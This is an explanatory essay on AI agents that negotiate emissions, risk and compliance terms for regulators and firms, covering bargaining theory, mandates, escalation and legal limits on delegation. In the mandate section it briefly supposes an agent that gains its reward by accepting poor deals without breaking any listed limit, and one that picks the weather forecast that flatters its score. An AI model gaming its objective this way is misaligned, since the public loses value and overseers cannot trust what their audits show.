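# AI agents that bargain for regulators and firms: how the deals work, how they fail and how to oversee them

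## What the agents would negotiate, and what exists today

A regulator is a public body that limits what firms may do and penalises those that break the limits. For example, an environmental agency caps what a power plant may emit, and a financial supervisor restricts how much risk a trading firm may carry. Regulators usually set these limits in advance, in a rule or a permit, and then spend much of their time settling with individual firms how the limits apply. People do that work today, but AI agents could take over part of it. One program would bargain for the regulator and others for the firms, and they could close deals in minutes.

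A bargaining agent is software authorized to make and accept offers without a person approving each one. The regulator or firm it acts for, called its principal, gives it a mandate that covers what to pursue, what the agent may concede and when it must stop and ask. A power company's mandate might tell its agent to buy permission to emit up to 30 extra kilograms of nitrogen oxides (smog-forming gases from combustion) in any hour, pay no more than half the resulting extra profit, and call the shift manager before buying for a third hour in a row.

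The time pressure comes from real-time markets, which set prices and quantities every few minutes or faster, close to the moment of delivery. Electricity is the standard example. Grids store little power, so supply has to match demand continuously. In much of the United States and in Australia, a market operator collects bids from generators and uses software to select the cheapest set of plants that can meet demand, repeating the calculation every five minutes. When a large plant fails on a hot afternoon, the price can jump from tens of dollars a megawatt-hour to thousands and fall back before lawyers could respond. Permission to run a plant harder is very valuable during the spike but loses almost all its value when the spike ends.

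### Three bargains

The first example is emissions, with illustrative figures. Suppose an older gas plant is allowed to emit 100 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. The price of power reaches $900 a megawatt-hour, and the plant's running costs are $100 a megawatt-hour. The plant could produce another 20 megawatt-hours if it went 25 kilograms over its limit, which would add $16,000 to its profit. If the regulator puts the health damage at $80 a kilogram, or $2,000 in all, any payment from the plant between $2,000 and $16,000 leaves both sides better off than their fallback, which is what they get without a deal. Here, the fallback is that the plant stays under its limit and doesn't produce the extra power.

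A bargain over financial risk would work similarly. Suppose a trading firm is allowed to hold positions worth up to $200 million during the day. At 11 a.m., a client places an order that would raise the firm's positions to $230 million until the market closes. The firm offers $6 million of additional collateral, meaning cash that it forfeits if it cannot pay its debts. That would cover a 20% fall in the value of the extra $30 million, but not the losses of other firms if this one failed and had to sell everything it held at once.

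Negotiations over compliance terms move more slowly. For example, an inspector orders a factory to replace a leaking seal within 10 days, but the part takes 24 days to arrive. Without a deal, the factory would have to shut on the tenth day, so it offers to run at 70% of normal output until the repair. If the leak is proportional to output, the neighbours would breathe less of it on each of the first ten days but more in total, the equivalent of 16.8 days at full leak instead of 10. To keep the total unchanged, the factory would have to run at about 42%. The two sides don't need to settle this in five minutes, so an agent's main advantage would be its low cost.

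In each case the limit protects people who take no part in the talks: residents downwind, other firms and their creditors, and the factory's neighbours. The regulator bargains on their behalf, using its own estimate of what they could lose.

### How regulators bargain now

Owen (2023), in *The Negotiable Implementation of Environmental Law*, found flexibility throughout environmental law, and found that regulators, companies and interest groups routinely negotiate how it is applied. He drew on literature reviews and interviews with practitioners, and argues that the field's reputation for rigid mandates is often mistaken. Interviews are better for showing that a practice is widespread than for measuring its extent, but people inside the agencies describe the work in the same way.

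One of them is Ben Grumbles, who heads the association of US state environmental agencies. In *The Art and Science of Environmental Negotiation*, Grumbles (2024) finds negotiation "at virtually every step of the way". His main example is the 1994 policy on combined sewers, which carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe and overflow in storms. The statute did not deal adequately with the overflows, so the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the states, local communities and environmental groups informally negotiated a framework of minimum controls and long-term plans. Congress made the policy binding in 2000 by requiring every permit for such overflows to conform to it. Grumbles also says the states do between 70% and 95% of the work of running federal environmental programmes, depending on how it is counted. A bargaining agent for "the regulator" would therefore in practice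 have to serve dozens of agencies with different staffs and local conditions.

Trades across limits also have a precedent in the EPA's Project XL, which in the 1990s let a company propose, for example, emitting more of one pollutant than its permit allowed in exchange for less of another. The agency chose at the outset not to set standards or baselines for these proposals, so officials had little to judge an offer against. An agent would face a worse version of this problem, because it cannot compare an offer with a baseline that its principal never supplied.

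### Coase's argument and its conditions

The theoretical case for bargaining over harm comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door $100 a day, and a filter would cost $60 a day. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because that is cheaper than compensating the laundry. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry buys the filter because that is cheaper than putting up with the smoke. The filter is installed in both cases, and the initial right determines who pays for it. If the filter cost $150 a day, the smoke would continue in both cases, because bargaining leads the two businesses to the cheaper option.

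Coase made this argument in 1960 against the assumption that government should automatically tax or restrict the polluter. According to Libecap's *Where's Coase?*, he held that a government remedy could cost more than the harm it cured. He asked policymakers to compare the full costs of each arrangement, including bargaining, and did not claim that bargaining was always best.

The argument holds only if someone has defined the rights and transaction costs are low. Transaction costs are whatever people spend on finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. They may be small for one factory and one laundry, but they are prohibitive for a power plant and 200,000 residents, which is the usual justification for having a regulator.

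Low bargaining costs may not be enough to make a deal hold. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with machines and so harm one another through the product market. Each firm gains by automating, no matter what its rivals do, so every firm that signs a pact to hold back has a reason to break it. The paper concludes that the pact fails "even with costless negotiation". The same logic applies to any group of firms that would each profit by cheating on a joint promise. This is also a reason to include a regulator in the bargain, since a regulator can fine a firm that cheats.

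Libecap disputes the premise on different grounds. He lists eleven major US environmental and natural-resource laws enacted since 1970 and finds that none was built on Coase's approach. Bargaining was added later and plays a minor role. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, for instance, required new plants in areas with substandard air to obtain matching reductions from another facility. He argues that transaction costs can't explain this pattern, because governments have created tradable rights even for fish and smog, where rights are hard to define. Examples include fishing quotas and allowances (permits to emit a fixed quantity) for sulphur dioxide, for greenhouse gases in regional schemes and for smog-forming pollution in southern California. He attributes the pattern instead to rent-seeking: politicians, officials and organised interests preferred mandates because mandates let them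 direct who gained and who paid.

That is good evidence against the claim that tradable rights were impossible. It is weaker evidence about why people generally do not bargain, because those schemes traded standard units under a known total. That is far easier than agreeing with everyone downwind on a price for one plant's extra emissions during one hour. Each explanation could be right in some places. But if Libecap is even partly right, cheap agents would remove only one of two obstacles. A firm usually cannot pay to exceed a limit in its permit, and a legislature would have to change the law to allow it.

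### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is the fullest statement of the hope that software could make Coase's bargains practical. Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. He imagines each person with an agent that knows their circumstances and deals with millions of other agents. In his central example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child signals a high price for diesel vehicles entering the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below and clear a route. When a factory wants to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and name a joint price.

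The truck faces a posted price and decides whether to pay it, without haggling, and regulators can post prices without any agents. Canada's federal system for large emitters comes close to this, at least as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal, 2026) describes it. A regulated firm that exceeds its limit either pays a set penalty or hands in credits from approved projects that cut emissions elsewhere. The penalty was $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2022 and is scheduled to rise to $170 in 2030. A fixed charge suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever and whenever it enters the air. Nitrogen oxides do more harm on a still day beside a school, but a regulator could publish a schedule of prices by hour and place. Bargaining adds something only where the right terms depend on facts that a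 regulator could not anticipate in a schedule, such as the delivery date of a seal.

Some critics object that agents merely replace legal fees with computing costs. Krier replies that the remaining cost would hardly matter, because what costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. He offers no measurement to support this conjecture. Others worry that richer people will have better agents, and for this he proposes public vouchers or a basic allocation of computing power for everyone. He concedes that someone must still decide who starts with which right, and that the choice affects more than fairness, since a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply just because he needs cash. Krier leaves that decision to existing law and democratic politics.

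Krier's answer on holdouts is weaker. One homeowner can block a development by demanding an absurd sum, so he proposes that residents privately enter the lowest price they would accept and that software combine the entries into a single offer at a common price. He says residents would then gain nothing by inflating their figures. That is true only if no single entry affects the price, and where every owner must consent, the highest entry may well affect it. He also proposes charging chronic overbidders in proportion to the price they claim, which would help but would also penalise people who really do value their homes that highly.

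Krier takes the most pressing objection to a regulator's agent from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Whoever holds political power cannot credibly promise not to use it tomorrow, because no outside body enforces contracts against the state. A plant that pays for extra emissions at noon has to trust that the agency won't void the payment an hour later. Krier proposes public records of deals, which make reneging more politically damaging, and automated auditing of government. Neither forces the state to keep its word. Courts that can rule against an agency partly do, but they take months.

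In Krier's scheme, the state still defines property rights, runs the courts that make a defaulting truck company pay its fee, and forbids some actions outright, such as engineering a pandemic, which he thinks must never carry a price. He wants it to give up the detailed planning of who may do what and where. Having an agency's agent bargain with a plant's agent departs from his proposal because the state becomes a party to the deals as well as their guarantor. In his example, the truck company pays the family that breathes the fumes, but when a plant pays a regulator, the people downwind get nothing unless the agency passes the money on.

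### Cheaper deals, more deals

Economists who have studied the same fall in costs are more guarded. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) list the tasks that make up transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, monitoring compliance) and argue that agents could do all of them at very low marginal cost. Standard bargaining theory assumes that people are impatient to finish. Agents are limited by computing power instead, so they can start talks earlier, run many at once and continue for longer. The chapter focuses on consumers, relies mostly on economic theory and leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

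Shahidi and colleagues make two points that matter for regulators, the first of which is about congestion. When AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, employers receive too many and struggle to pick the right candidate. Regulators could likewise receive too many requests for exceptions. Today a firm asks for a later repair date only when the matter is worth a lawyer's fee, which filters out frivolous requests. An agent could ask every day for every machine. Charging a fee per request would restore some of that filter, much as Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to start charging for posts.

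The other point is that some parties will find it harder than others to tell an agent what they want. A person selling a house cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors in describing them can compound. In a negotiation over extra emissions, the power plant resembles the seller. The regulator is much more like the buyer, because it has to weigh health, reliability of supply, fairness between firms and precedent. Firms will therefore probably get usable agents first.

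That imbalance could matter a good deal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they expect the gap to widen if agents deal at high frequency, because a small edge recurs in every transaction. They also warn of contagion, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when, on the common account, automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They call an agent economy permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the ordinary economy, and they suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, to stop a failure from spreading. Such barriers would be hard to build around the bargains described here, because a deal for extra emissions changes what comes out of a chimney within minutes. They also say that people must put safeguards in place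 beforehand, because human oversight in real time "will often be impossible", and this recommendation is easier to apply here.

### What already runs

The closest existing systems are in electricity markets. An autobidder is software that submits a firm's bids automatically, often supplied by an outside provider. It is useful to owners of large batteries, who must decide every few minutes whether to charge, discharge or wait. Several US market operators run automated mitigation, a routine in the market's clearing software that tests bids for market power (a seller's ability to push up the price) and replaces those that fail. Software acting for firms therefore already interacts at market speed with software enforcing public rules, but the two do not bargain. The autobidder submits a price and a quantity, the check accepts or replaces them, and neither side makes a counter-offer. Clearing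 houses in finance are comparable. They guarantee trades between buyers and sellers and can demand more collateral during the day when prices move, and they also generally work from set rules and models.

The remaining evidence comes from research. The learning agents that Welsh and colleagues built for firms in the Canadian credit market trade only in simulation, where the regulator is a fixed set of rules. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether self-interested agents built on language models can cooperate in a bargaining task. It describes how agents use contracts that they negotiate and execute themselves as "largely unexplored". It argues that contracts matter because an operator can start and stop an agent at will, so the agent may have no lasting reputation to make its promises believable. In Britain, the government's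 research agency ARIA has published a programme thesis on agents that would negotiate and verify on people's behalf. It sets out a research aim and reports no system in use.

Published testimony suggests that no regulator yet lets an agent concede terms to firms' agents, but it does not settle the matter. Grumbles wrote of environmental agencies in August 2024 that "machines are not the negotiators, at least not yet", though this may have changed in the two years since. Shahidi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the consumer agents they analysed did not yet exist in the form they imagined. Neither work included a survey of regulators, so there could be a pilot that neither mentions. On this evidence, the full arrangement is a proposal. Software that can make concessions in a regulator's name has no established counterpart, since today's automated checks can only accept a firm's bid or overrule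 it.

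## How two agents reach a deal, and what decides who gains

Two agents that bargain over extra emissions have to settle a quantity and a payment. The quantity determines the total gain from the deal, which the payment divides between them. Most of the theory concerns the payment, because a firm and a regulator can agree on the best quantity and still disagree about how to split the gain.

In an invented example, a plant has reached its emission limit and would gain 100x − x² dollars from emitting x extra units during the next half-hour. The plant uses its most profitable capacity first, so each extra unit adds less profit than the one before. Each also does $40 of harm downwind. The thirtieth unit adds $41 to the plant's profit and the thirty-first only $39, so the efficient quantity is 30. The plant then gains $2,100 and the public suffers $1,200 of harm, which leaves a surplus (the total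 gain from the deal before anyone divides it) of $900. The $40 figure holds for this plant alone, and each unit could do more harm if many plants struck such deals in the same hour.

### One negotiation, step by step

Before the talks start, each principal gives its agent a mandate. The plant's agent gets the profit formula and an instruction to pay no more than $2,100 for 30 units. The regulator's agent gets the $40 estimate, a minimum payment of $1,200 and an order to call a duty officer if the plant asks for more than 35 units.

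The agents then follow the alternating-offers protocol, the standard format in bargaining theory. One agent makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer. They continue until one accepts or time runs out. Suppose they have agreed on 30 units. The plant's agent offers $1,300 and the regulator's agent asks for $1,900.

Some automated negotiators use a rule to decide who concedes next. Each agent works out what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, as a share of what it would lose if the talks failed, and the agent with the smaller share concedes. The plant would keep $800 under its own offer and $200 under the regulator's, so accepting would cost it $600 out of $800, or 75%. The regulator would lose $600 out of $700, or 86%. The plant's agent therefore concedes, by just enough to make the regulator's agent the next to move. If offers are in multiples of $10,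 the plant's agent raises its offer to $1,410, the regulator's agent comes down to $1,880, and they meet at $1,650 about two dozen offers later. The rule requires each agent to know the other side's figures, and a plant has an obvious reason to understate its profit.

When one agent accepts the other's offer, the agents write a record that both principals can read. It states the quantity, the payment, the half-hour it covers and the penalty for going over. The plant pays its $1,650 once the chimney monitor's reading arrives, and if it emitted 32 units, the last two are an ordinary violation. If neither agent accepts an offer before the deadline, the plant stays under its old limit and owes nothing.

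### The Nash solution

The rule ends at $1,650 because that payment maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. For a payment p, the product is (2,100 − p)(p − 1,200). It is 180,000 at $1,500 and 202,500 at $1,650, where each side gains $450.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proved that only the deal with the largest product satisfies four conditions for a reasonable outcome. The bargainers should not pass over a deal that both would prefer. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal, and neither should changing the scale on which one side measures its satisfaction. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally, which was Nash's way of expressing equal bargaining skill.

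When both sides value each dollar equally, Nash's solution gives them the same money profit. Without money, the gains can look lopsided. In Nash's own example, two people swap items such as a book, a ball and a pen, and the best exchange gives one a gain of 12 and the other a gain of 5, each measured on that person's own scale. Regulators often bargain without money too. For example, an agency that may not sell permission to emit can still ask for lower emissions overnight in return for granting it.

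There is also a less formal reason to expect an even split. The economist Rasmusen argues that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough. These reasons don't make an even split fair, and an agency might reasonably ask why a plant should keep half the gain from using air that the law reserves for other people, and tell its agent to hold out for more.

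### What counts as the fallback

Now suppose the region is short of power, and the public would lose $500 to blackouts without the plant's extra output. The plant's profit and the harm per unit are unchanged, but the regulator has more to lose if the talks fail. A deal is now worth $1,400 more to the two sides together than no deal, so each gains $700 under an equal split, and the plant's payment falls from $1,650 to $1,400. The public ends up $200 ahead instead of $450.

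The plant has therefore profited from the shortage, so its owner has a reason to let shortages develop, for instance by putting off maintenance on a cleaner unit until a heatwave. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a similar tactic in government budgets, for which he borrows the name "coercive deficiency". An agency spends its annual allowance so early in the year that nobody can refuse it more money.

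Some alternatives don't belong in the fallback. Suppose the plant could walk away from the regulator and make $300 by selling its spare fuel. The plant already expects $450 from the deal, so it has no reason to leave for $300, and the payment should stay at $1,650. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this reasoning in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment*. They report that it predicted outcomes well compared with the usual practice of treating every outside option as a fallback. A regulator's agent built on the usual practice would enter the $300 as the plant's fallback, which would cut the payment to $1,500 and give away $150. The blackout does belong in the fallback, because it happens if time runs out, without either side choosing it.

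Nash also assumed that neither side can affect the other without its consent, but a polluter can. During the talks, a plant might exceed its limit and risk a fine, or cut output to make the shortage worse. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* studies bargaining in which both sides keep making such choices until they agree. Sufficiently patient players can then face delays and wasteful outcomes, even if they are fully rational and know everything about each other. Faster agents would not necessarily prevent these delays, because their length in the model depends on what the two sides can do to each other before they agree, not on how impatient they are.

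### Haste and the last offer

The equal split also assumes that delay hurts both sides equally. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out what happens when delay hurts one side more. In the best-known version of his model, each side has a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one more round of talks. A regulator with a factor of 0.90 loses 10% of the value with each round.

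Let d1 be the factor of the side that proposes first and d2 that of the side that responds. The proposer's share of the surplus is then:

(1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

The formula follows from what each side could get by refusing an offer. The firm gets a share v when it proposes, and the regulator gets a share w when it proposes. If the regulator refuses the firm's offer, it can propose in the next round and get w, which is worth d2·w now. The firm offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so v = 1 − d2·w. By the same reasoning, w = 1 − d1·v, and combining the two equations gives the formula.

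With a patient firm (0.99) proposing first to a hurried regulator (0.90), the firm takes about 92% of the $900 and pays roughly $1,274, only $74 more than the harm. Letting the regulator open would barely help, since the firm would still get about 91%. Exchanging offers a thousand times as quickly would not help much either. Both agents would lose less value per round, but the regulator would still lose it about ten times as fast as the firm, so the firm would again take about 91%.

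When a price spike is fading, a plant has no advantage in patience, because delay shrinks the whole deal and both sides lose at the same rate. With discount factors of 0.90 each, the first proposer gets about 53%. The split becomes lopsided only when delay hurts one side more, as when an official has a grid operator on the phone or a plant has already promised the power to a customer.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected these haggling models to Nash's solution. They considered two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that talks collapse. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's, provided that the modeller uses the right fallback. This is what each side receives while talks continue if the pressure is impatience, or what each side receives after talks collapse if the pressure is that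 risk. An agency would therefore need to know which pressure its agent faces before giving it the correct fallback.

In another version of Rubinstein's model, each side loses a fixed sum per round. If a round costs the firm $4 and the regulator $5, and the firm proposes first, the firm gets the entire $900. A $1 difference probably won't matter that much in practice. People in laboratory experiments often depart from the theory, partly because of their ideas about fairness, and agents built on language models may depart from it in other ways. The model is more useful as a warning that a regulator should not let its agent reveal that waiting is expensive.

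Rubinstein's game can go on forever, but a market interval closes at a fixed time, which gives great power to whoever makes the last offer. If there is time for only one offer and the firm makes it, the regulator's agent faces a choice between $1,200 and nothing, and the firm keeps almost all of the $900. If there is time for a second offer, the regulator's agent can make it, so with the same discount factors as before, the firm has to concede $810 at the start and keeps only $90. With a third offer, the firm's share rises back to about $892.

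An agent could gain an advantage by stalling until the other side has no time to answer. The rules of the exchange therefore need to specify who makes the last offer. Choosing that agent at random would remove the reason to stall. So would a rule that imposes a preset division if the agents have agreed on the quantity but not the payment.

### Binding yourself first

Besides patience and deadlines, commitment can affect who gains. Any payment between $1,200 and $2,100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, so either would concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house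 is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling observed that a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. Software suits this well. If the plant's agent provably cannot pay more than $1,250, the regulator does best to accept a gain of $50. The plant is likewise left with $50 if the regulator's agent provably cannot accept less than $2,050. The side that commits first gets most of the gain, as long as the other side finds out in time.

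If both sides load their limits in the morning without seeing the other's, they are like Schelling's two bargainers who each post a binding letter before the other's arrives. The plant cannot go above $1,250 and the regulator cannot go below $2,050, so there is no deal and $900 is lost. People can sometimes negotiate their way out of such a deadlock, but an agent that could do so would not have been committed to its limit.

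A commitment is also weak if someone can be persuaded to undo it. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Likewise, a regulator could call the plant's manager and ask for a new mandate. The limit holds only if the manager cannot change it before the half-hour is over and the regulator can verify that.

A regulator that cannot credibly refuse a deal is in a weak position. In the shortage, the public would lose $500 without a deal, so any payment above $700 leaves it better off than no deal. If the plant has bound itself to pay no more than $750, the regulator will accept that amount. The plant then keeps $1,350, and the public bears $450 of uncompensated harm.

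One defence is a legal minimum. Schelling notes that American negotiators have a firm position abroad when a statute limits what they may concede and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it. A legislature could forbid an agency's agent to accept less than the estimated harm, here $1,200. Schelling thought a principle made a more convincing commitment than an arbitrary figure, so "never below the harm" should be more convincing than "never below $1,317". But the minimum works only if the plant believes that the agency would accept a blackout. If the agency has granted a waiver in every previous shortage, the plant will expect another.

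Reputation also helps a regulator hold firm, because it deals with many plants and can say that a concession to one would oblige it to make the same concession to all. Schelling adds that this works only when the offers and outcomes are public, so confidential deals tend to favour a firm with a single plant. He also mentions negotiators who are rewarded more for reaching agreement than for the terms they get. An agency would create that weakness in its own agent if it judged the agent by the number of deals closed.

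A power company might threaten to shut a second plant unless it gets cheap permission for the first. Shutting the plant would lose the company money, so the threat has force only if the company can bind itself to carry it out. Schelling's protection against such threats is to restrict the agenda. If negotiators in tariff talks have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, they cannot give in to a threat about another product. An agency could similarly limit its agent to one plant and one half-hour. But separate talks can miss useful trades. In Schelling's example, two people who discuss two projects together would each carry out one, but if they discuss each project separately, they leave all the work to one of them.

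### A government that goes back on its word

Krier takes from Acemoglu the objection that a regulator may bind itself to a minimum price and still be free to break the deal afterwards. Suppose the plant in the example must pay in advance and sees a 20% chance that the agency will withdraw permission and keep the money. Thirty units are then worth $1,680 to the plant instead of $2,100. An agency that intends to keep its word still needs $1,200 to cover the harm, so an equal split of the remaining $480 gives a payment of $1,440. That is $210 less than the agency would receive if the plant knew it would keep its word. If the plant puts the chance above about 43%, no payment is acceptable to both sides.

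*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment on this commitment problem. Participants reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when only some players had them, but only large improvements had a significant effect. Participants also cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong. A laboratory experiment cannot show how much a power company would trust an agency, but this one gives some reason to doubt that a modest measure, such as publishing the deals, would be enough.

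Escrow would go further, and Krier suggests automating it for contracts too small to be worth enforcing in court. Here, an independent party could hold the $1,650 and release $55 to the agency for each unit the plant emits. If the agency withdrew permission after 10 units, it would receive $550 and the plant would get $1,100 back, so the agency could not profit by taking the money and cancelling. The agency could still take the plant's gains later, for example by tightening next year's permit.

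An agency also shouldn't give up every power to cancel. If the wind turns towards a school, the $40 estimate is wrong and the deal should stop. The agency can keep that power at a lower price by listing the grounds for cancellation in advance and automatically refunding the unused part of the payment. The plant then only has to estimate how likely the wind is to change, which is easier than guessing what officials might do.

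### Who starts with the right

So far the plant has needed permission to emit. Suppose instead that it has a legal right to emit as much as it likes. Without a deal it would emit 50 units, the point at which another unit adds nothing to its profit. It would gain $2,500 and do $2,000 of harm. The efficient quantity is still 30, but now the regulator has to pay for the reduction. Cutting 20 units costs the plant $400 and saves the public $800. If the two sides split the $400 net gain equally, the regulator pays the plant $600.

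A limit that the plant can break for a fixed fine falls between these two cases. If the plant is certain to pay a fine of $30 a unit, it would emit 35 units without a deal. It would keep $1,225 after the fine, while the public would receive $1,050 for $1,400 of harm. Moving to 30 units would add only $25 to their combined gains, and splitting that equally gives a payment of $862.50, well below the harm. A regulator that sets its fines too low therefore gives up most of its bargaining power before its agent makes an offer.

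The table measures each side's result against a baseline of no extra emissions and no payment. The plant emits 30 units under every deal, and the two results always add up to $900.

| Legal position | Without a deal | Payment under an equal split | Plant's result | Public's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant needs permission | No extra emissions | Plant pays $1,650 | +$450 | +$450 |
| Plant needs permission during a shortage | No extra emissions, $500 of blackout losses | Plant pays $1,400 | +$700 | +$200 |
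| Plant may exceed the limit for $30 a unit | 35 units | Plant pays $862.50 | +$1,237.50 | −$337.50 |
| Plant has a right to emit | 50 units | Regulator pays $600 | +$2,700 | −$1,800 |

Moving the right from the public to the plant shifts $2,250 between them, far more than the agents could win through skill or patience. This supports Krier's view that the initial allocation is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

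The quantity stays at 30 only because the example sets the harm at $40 no matter who holds the right. Krier cites the endowment effect, the tendency of people to demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. If residents would pay $40 to prevent a unit of pollution but would want $60 to permit one, the efficient quantity is 30 when the plant holds the right and 20 when the residents hold it. He leaves open whether agents should correct for this tendency or represent people as they are. A regulator's agent needs one of these figures in its mandate, and choosing $40 would mean permitting ten more units than the residents would accept at $60 each.

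## What authority an agent can be given, and who answers for the deal

The $40 estimate of harm is only one part of the regulator's mandate. A usable mandate states the agent's goal, the limits on its concessions, what it may reveal, how long its authority lasts and when it must hand the decision to a person, which is called escalation. The regulator's instructions for the plant that wants to emit 30 extra units might look like this.

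| Part of the mandate | Instruction to the regulator's agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | Get the highest payment after subtracting harm, at $40 a unit |
| Permitted concessions | Sell up to 35 units, never for less than $40 each |
| Disclosure | Reveal the harm estimate and the 35-unit cap if useful, but not what a delay or a blackout would cost the public |
| Duration | One half-hour, ending early if the wind forecast changes |
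| Escalation | Call the duty officer if the plant asks for more than 35 units or for a third deal in one day. If nobody answers in time, make no deal |

The plant's agent needs the same five parts. Its most sensitive figure is the most it would pay.

### When the objective is wrong

Suppose the agency rewards its agent for the number of deals it closes. The plant offers $1,201 for 30 units that do $1,200 of harm, and the agent accepts. Holding out for $1,650 could lose the deal and would not increase the agent's reward. The public gets $1 of the $900 surplus. The agent has stayed within every limit in the table, so an auditor looking for violations would find none. The agency might never learn what it lost, because only the plant knows its own profit.

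An agent told to raise as much money as possible would make a different mistake. It would sell the plant 50 units, the most the plant can profitably use, for up to $2,500. After subtracting the harm, the public would be at most $500 ahead, compared with as much as $900 at 30 units. The 35-unit cap prevents most of this loss, since the public could still be $875 ahead at 35 units. No cap on quantity helps with the $1,201 deal.

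The objective in the table avoids both mistakes but depends on the harm estimate. If the agent can choose between two weather forecasts, it will score best by using the one that implies less harm. The agency should therefore set the estimate and store it where the agent can read it but not change it.

### Setting limits that work at market speed

Some government advice on agents in general also applies to mandates. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) consists of four British regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must get human approval. It suggests, for instance, that an agent might have to stop when it needs payment details, and that its owner might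 restrict which data it can open. It also warns of "consent fatigue", where people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. According to Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, American and allied cybersecurity agencies similarly advise that an agent should have only the access its task requires and that a person should approve high-risk actions.

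Human approval is harder to arrange in a market that clears every five minutes. If the duty officer takes ten minutes to answer, escalating a deal has the same effect as refusing it, and this should be explicit in the mandate beforehand. A plant could also stay just under a threshold by asking for 35 units every half-hour, so the limits should cover daily totals as well as single deals.

Software updates can change what an agent is able to do in ways that are easy to miss. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update may add a data source, permit a new action or reduce human oversight while the product's purpose stays the same. It recommends that a contract specify the agent's original scope and a process for approving changes. An agency could go further and make the mandate valid only for one tested version of the software.

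The other side also needs to know what an agent has authority to do. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA now expects financial firms to work out how to identify a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. Estonia's government has drafted a bill for a central database showing which agent acts for whom. In ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, Cybernetica, a company that helped build the country's digital government, objects that registration achieves nothing unless agents also get a secure way to prove who they are. The government has also dropped companies from the first version, so a power plant could not register its agent.

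### Whether software can hold an agency's power

A firm can give its agent almost any authority it has. A regulator gets its authority from a legislature, which chose that regulator in particular to use it, and courts limit how far the regulator can delegate it.

In the United States, courts generally let an agency delegate decisions to its own staff. But in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency cannot delegate them to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted that a private company could calculate the sums needed for a telephone subsidy fund, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. Software looks like a tool of the staff if the agency runs it itself, but more like an outsider if a supplier trained it, hosts it and can alter it without asking the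 agency.

Under European Union law, whether a delegation is lawful depends more on how much discretion it transfers. In the leading case, *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steelmaker contested a demand for money under a scrap-metal scheme that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had left to private-law bodies to run. The Court of Justice said that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that can be checked against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the delegate would then be making policy. In 2014 the court applied this reasoning to uphold the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting on a fall in a share's price) in an emergency, because legislation set tight conditions for using it.

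By analogy with *Meroni*, an EU body could probably defend letting its agent sell up to 35 units for at least $40 each, but it would struggle to defend telling the agent to strike a fair balance between health and the supply of power. The analogy is limited because *Meroni* concerned legal bodies, not software, and because most environmental permits in Europe come from national authorities, which have their own rules on delegation.

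British courts presume that anyone given a discretion by Parliament must exercise it personally. They make a large exception for ministers, whose officials can act in their name. The exception comes from *Carltona* (1943), a case about a factory requisitioned in wartime, and rests partly on the fact that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do. It is unclear whether a minister could use software in the same way. The Social Security Act 1998 removes the doubt for some social security decisions by allowing a computer to make them if an official is responsible for its operation. One could read the Act as evidence that other regulators need similar permission, or as a precaution that wasn't legally necessary.

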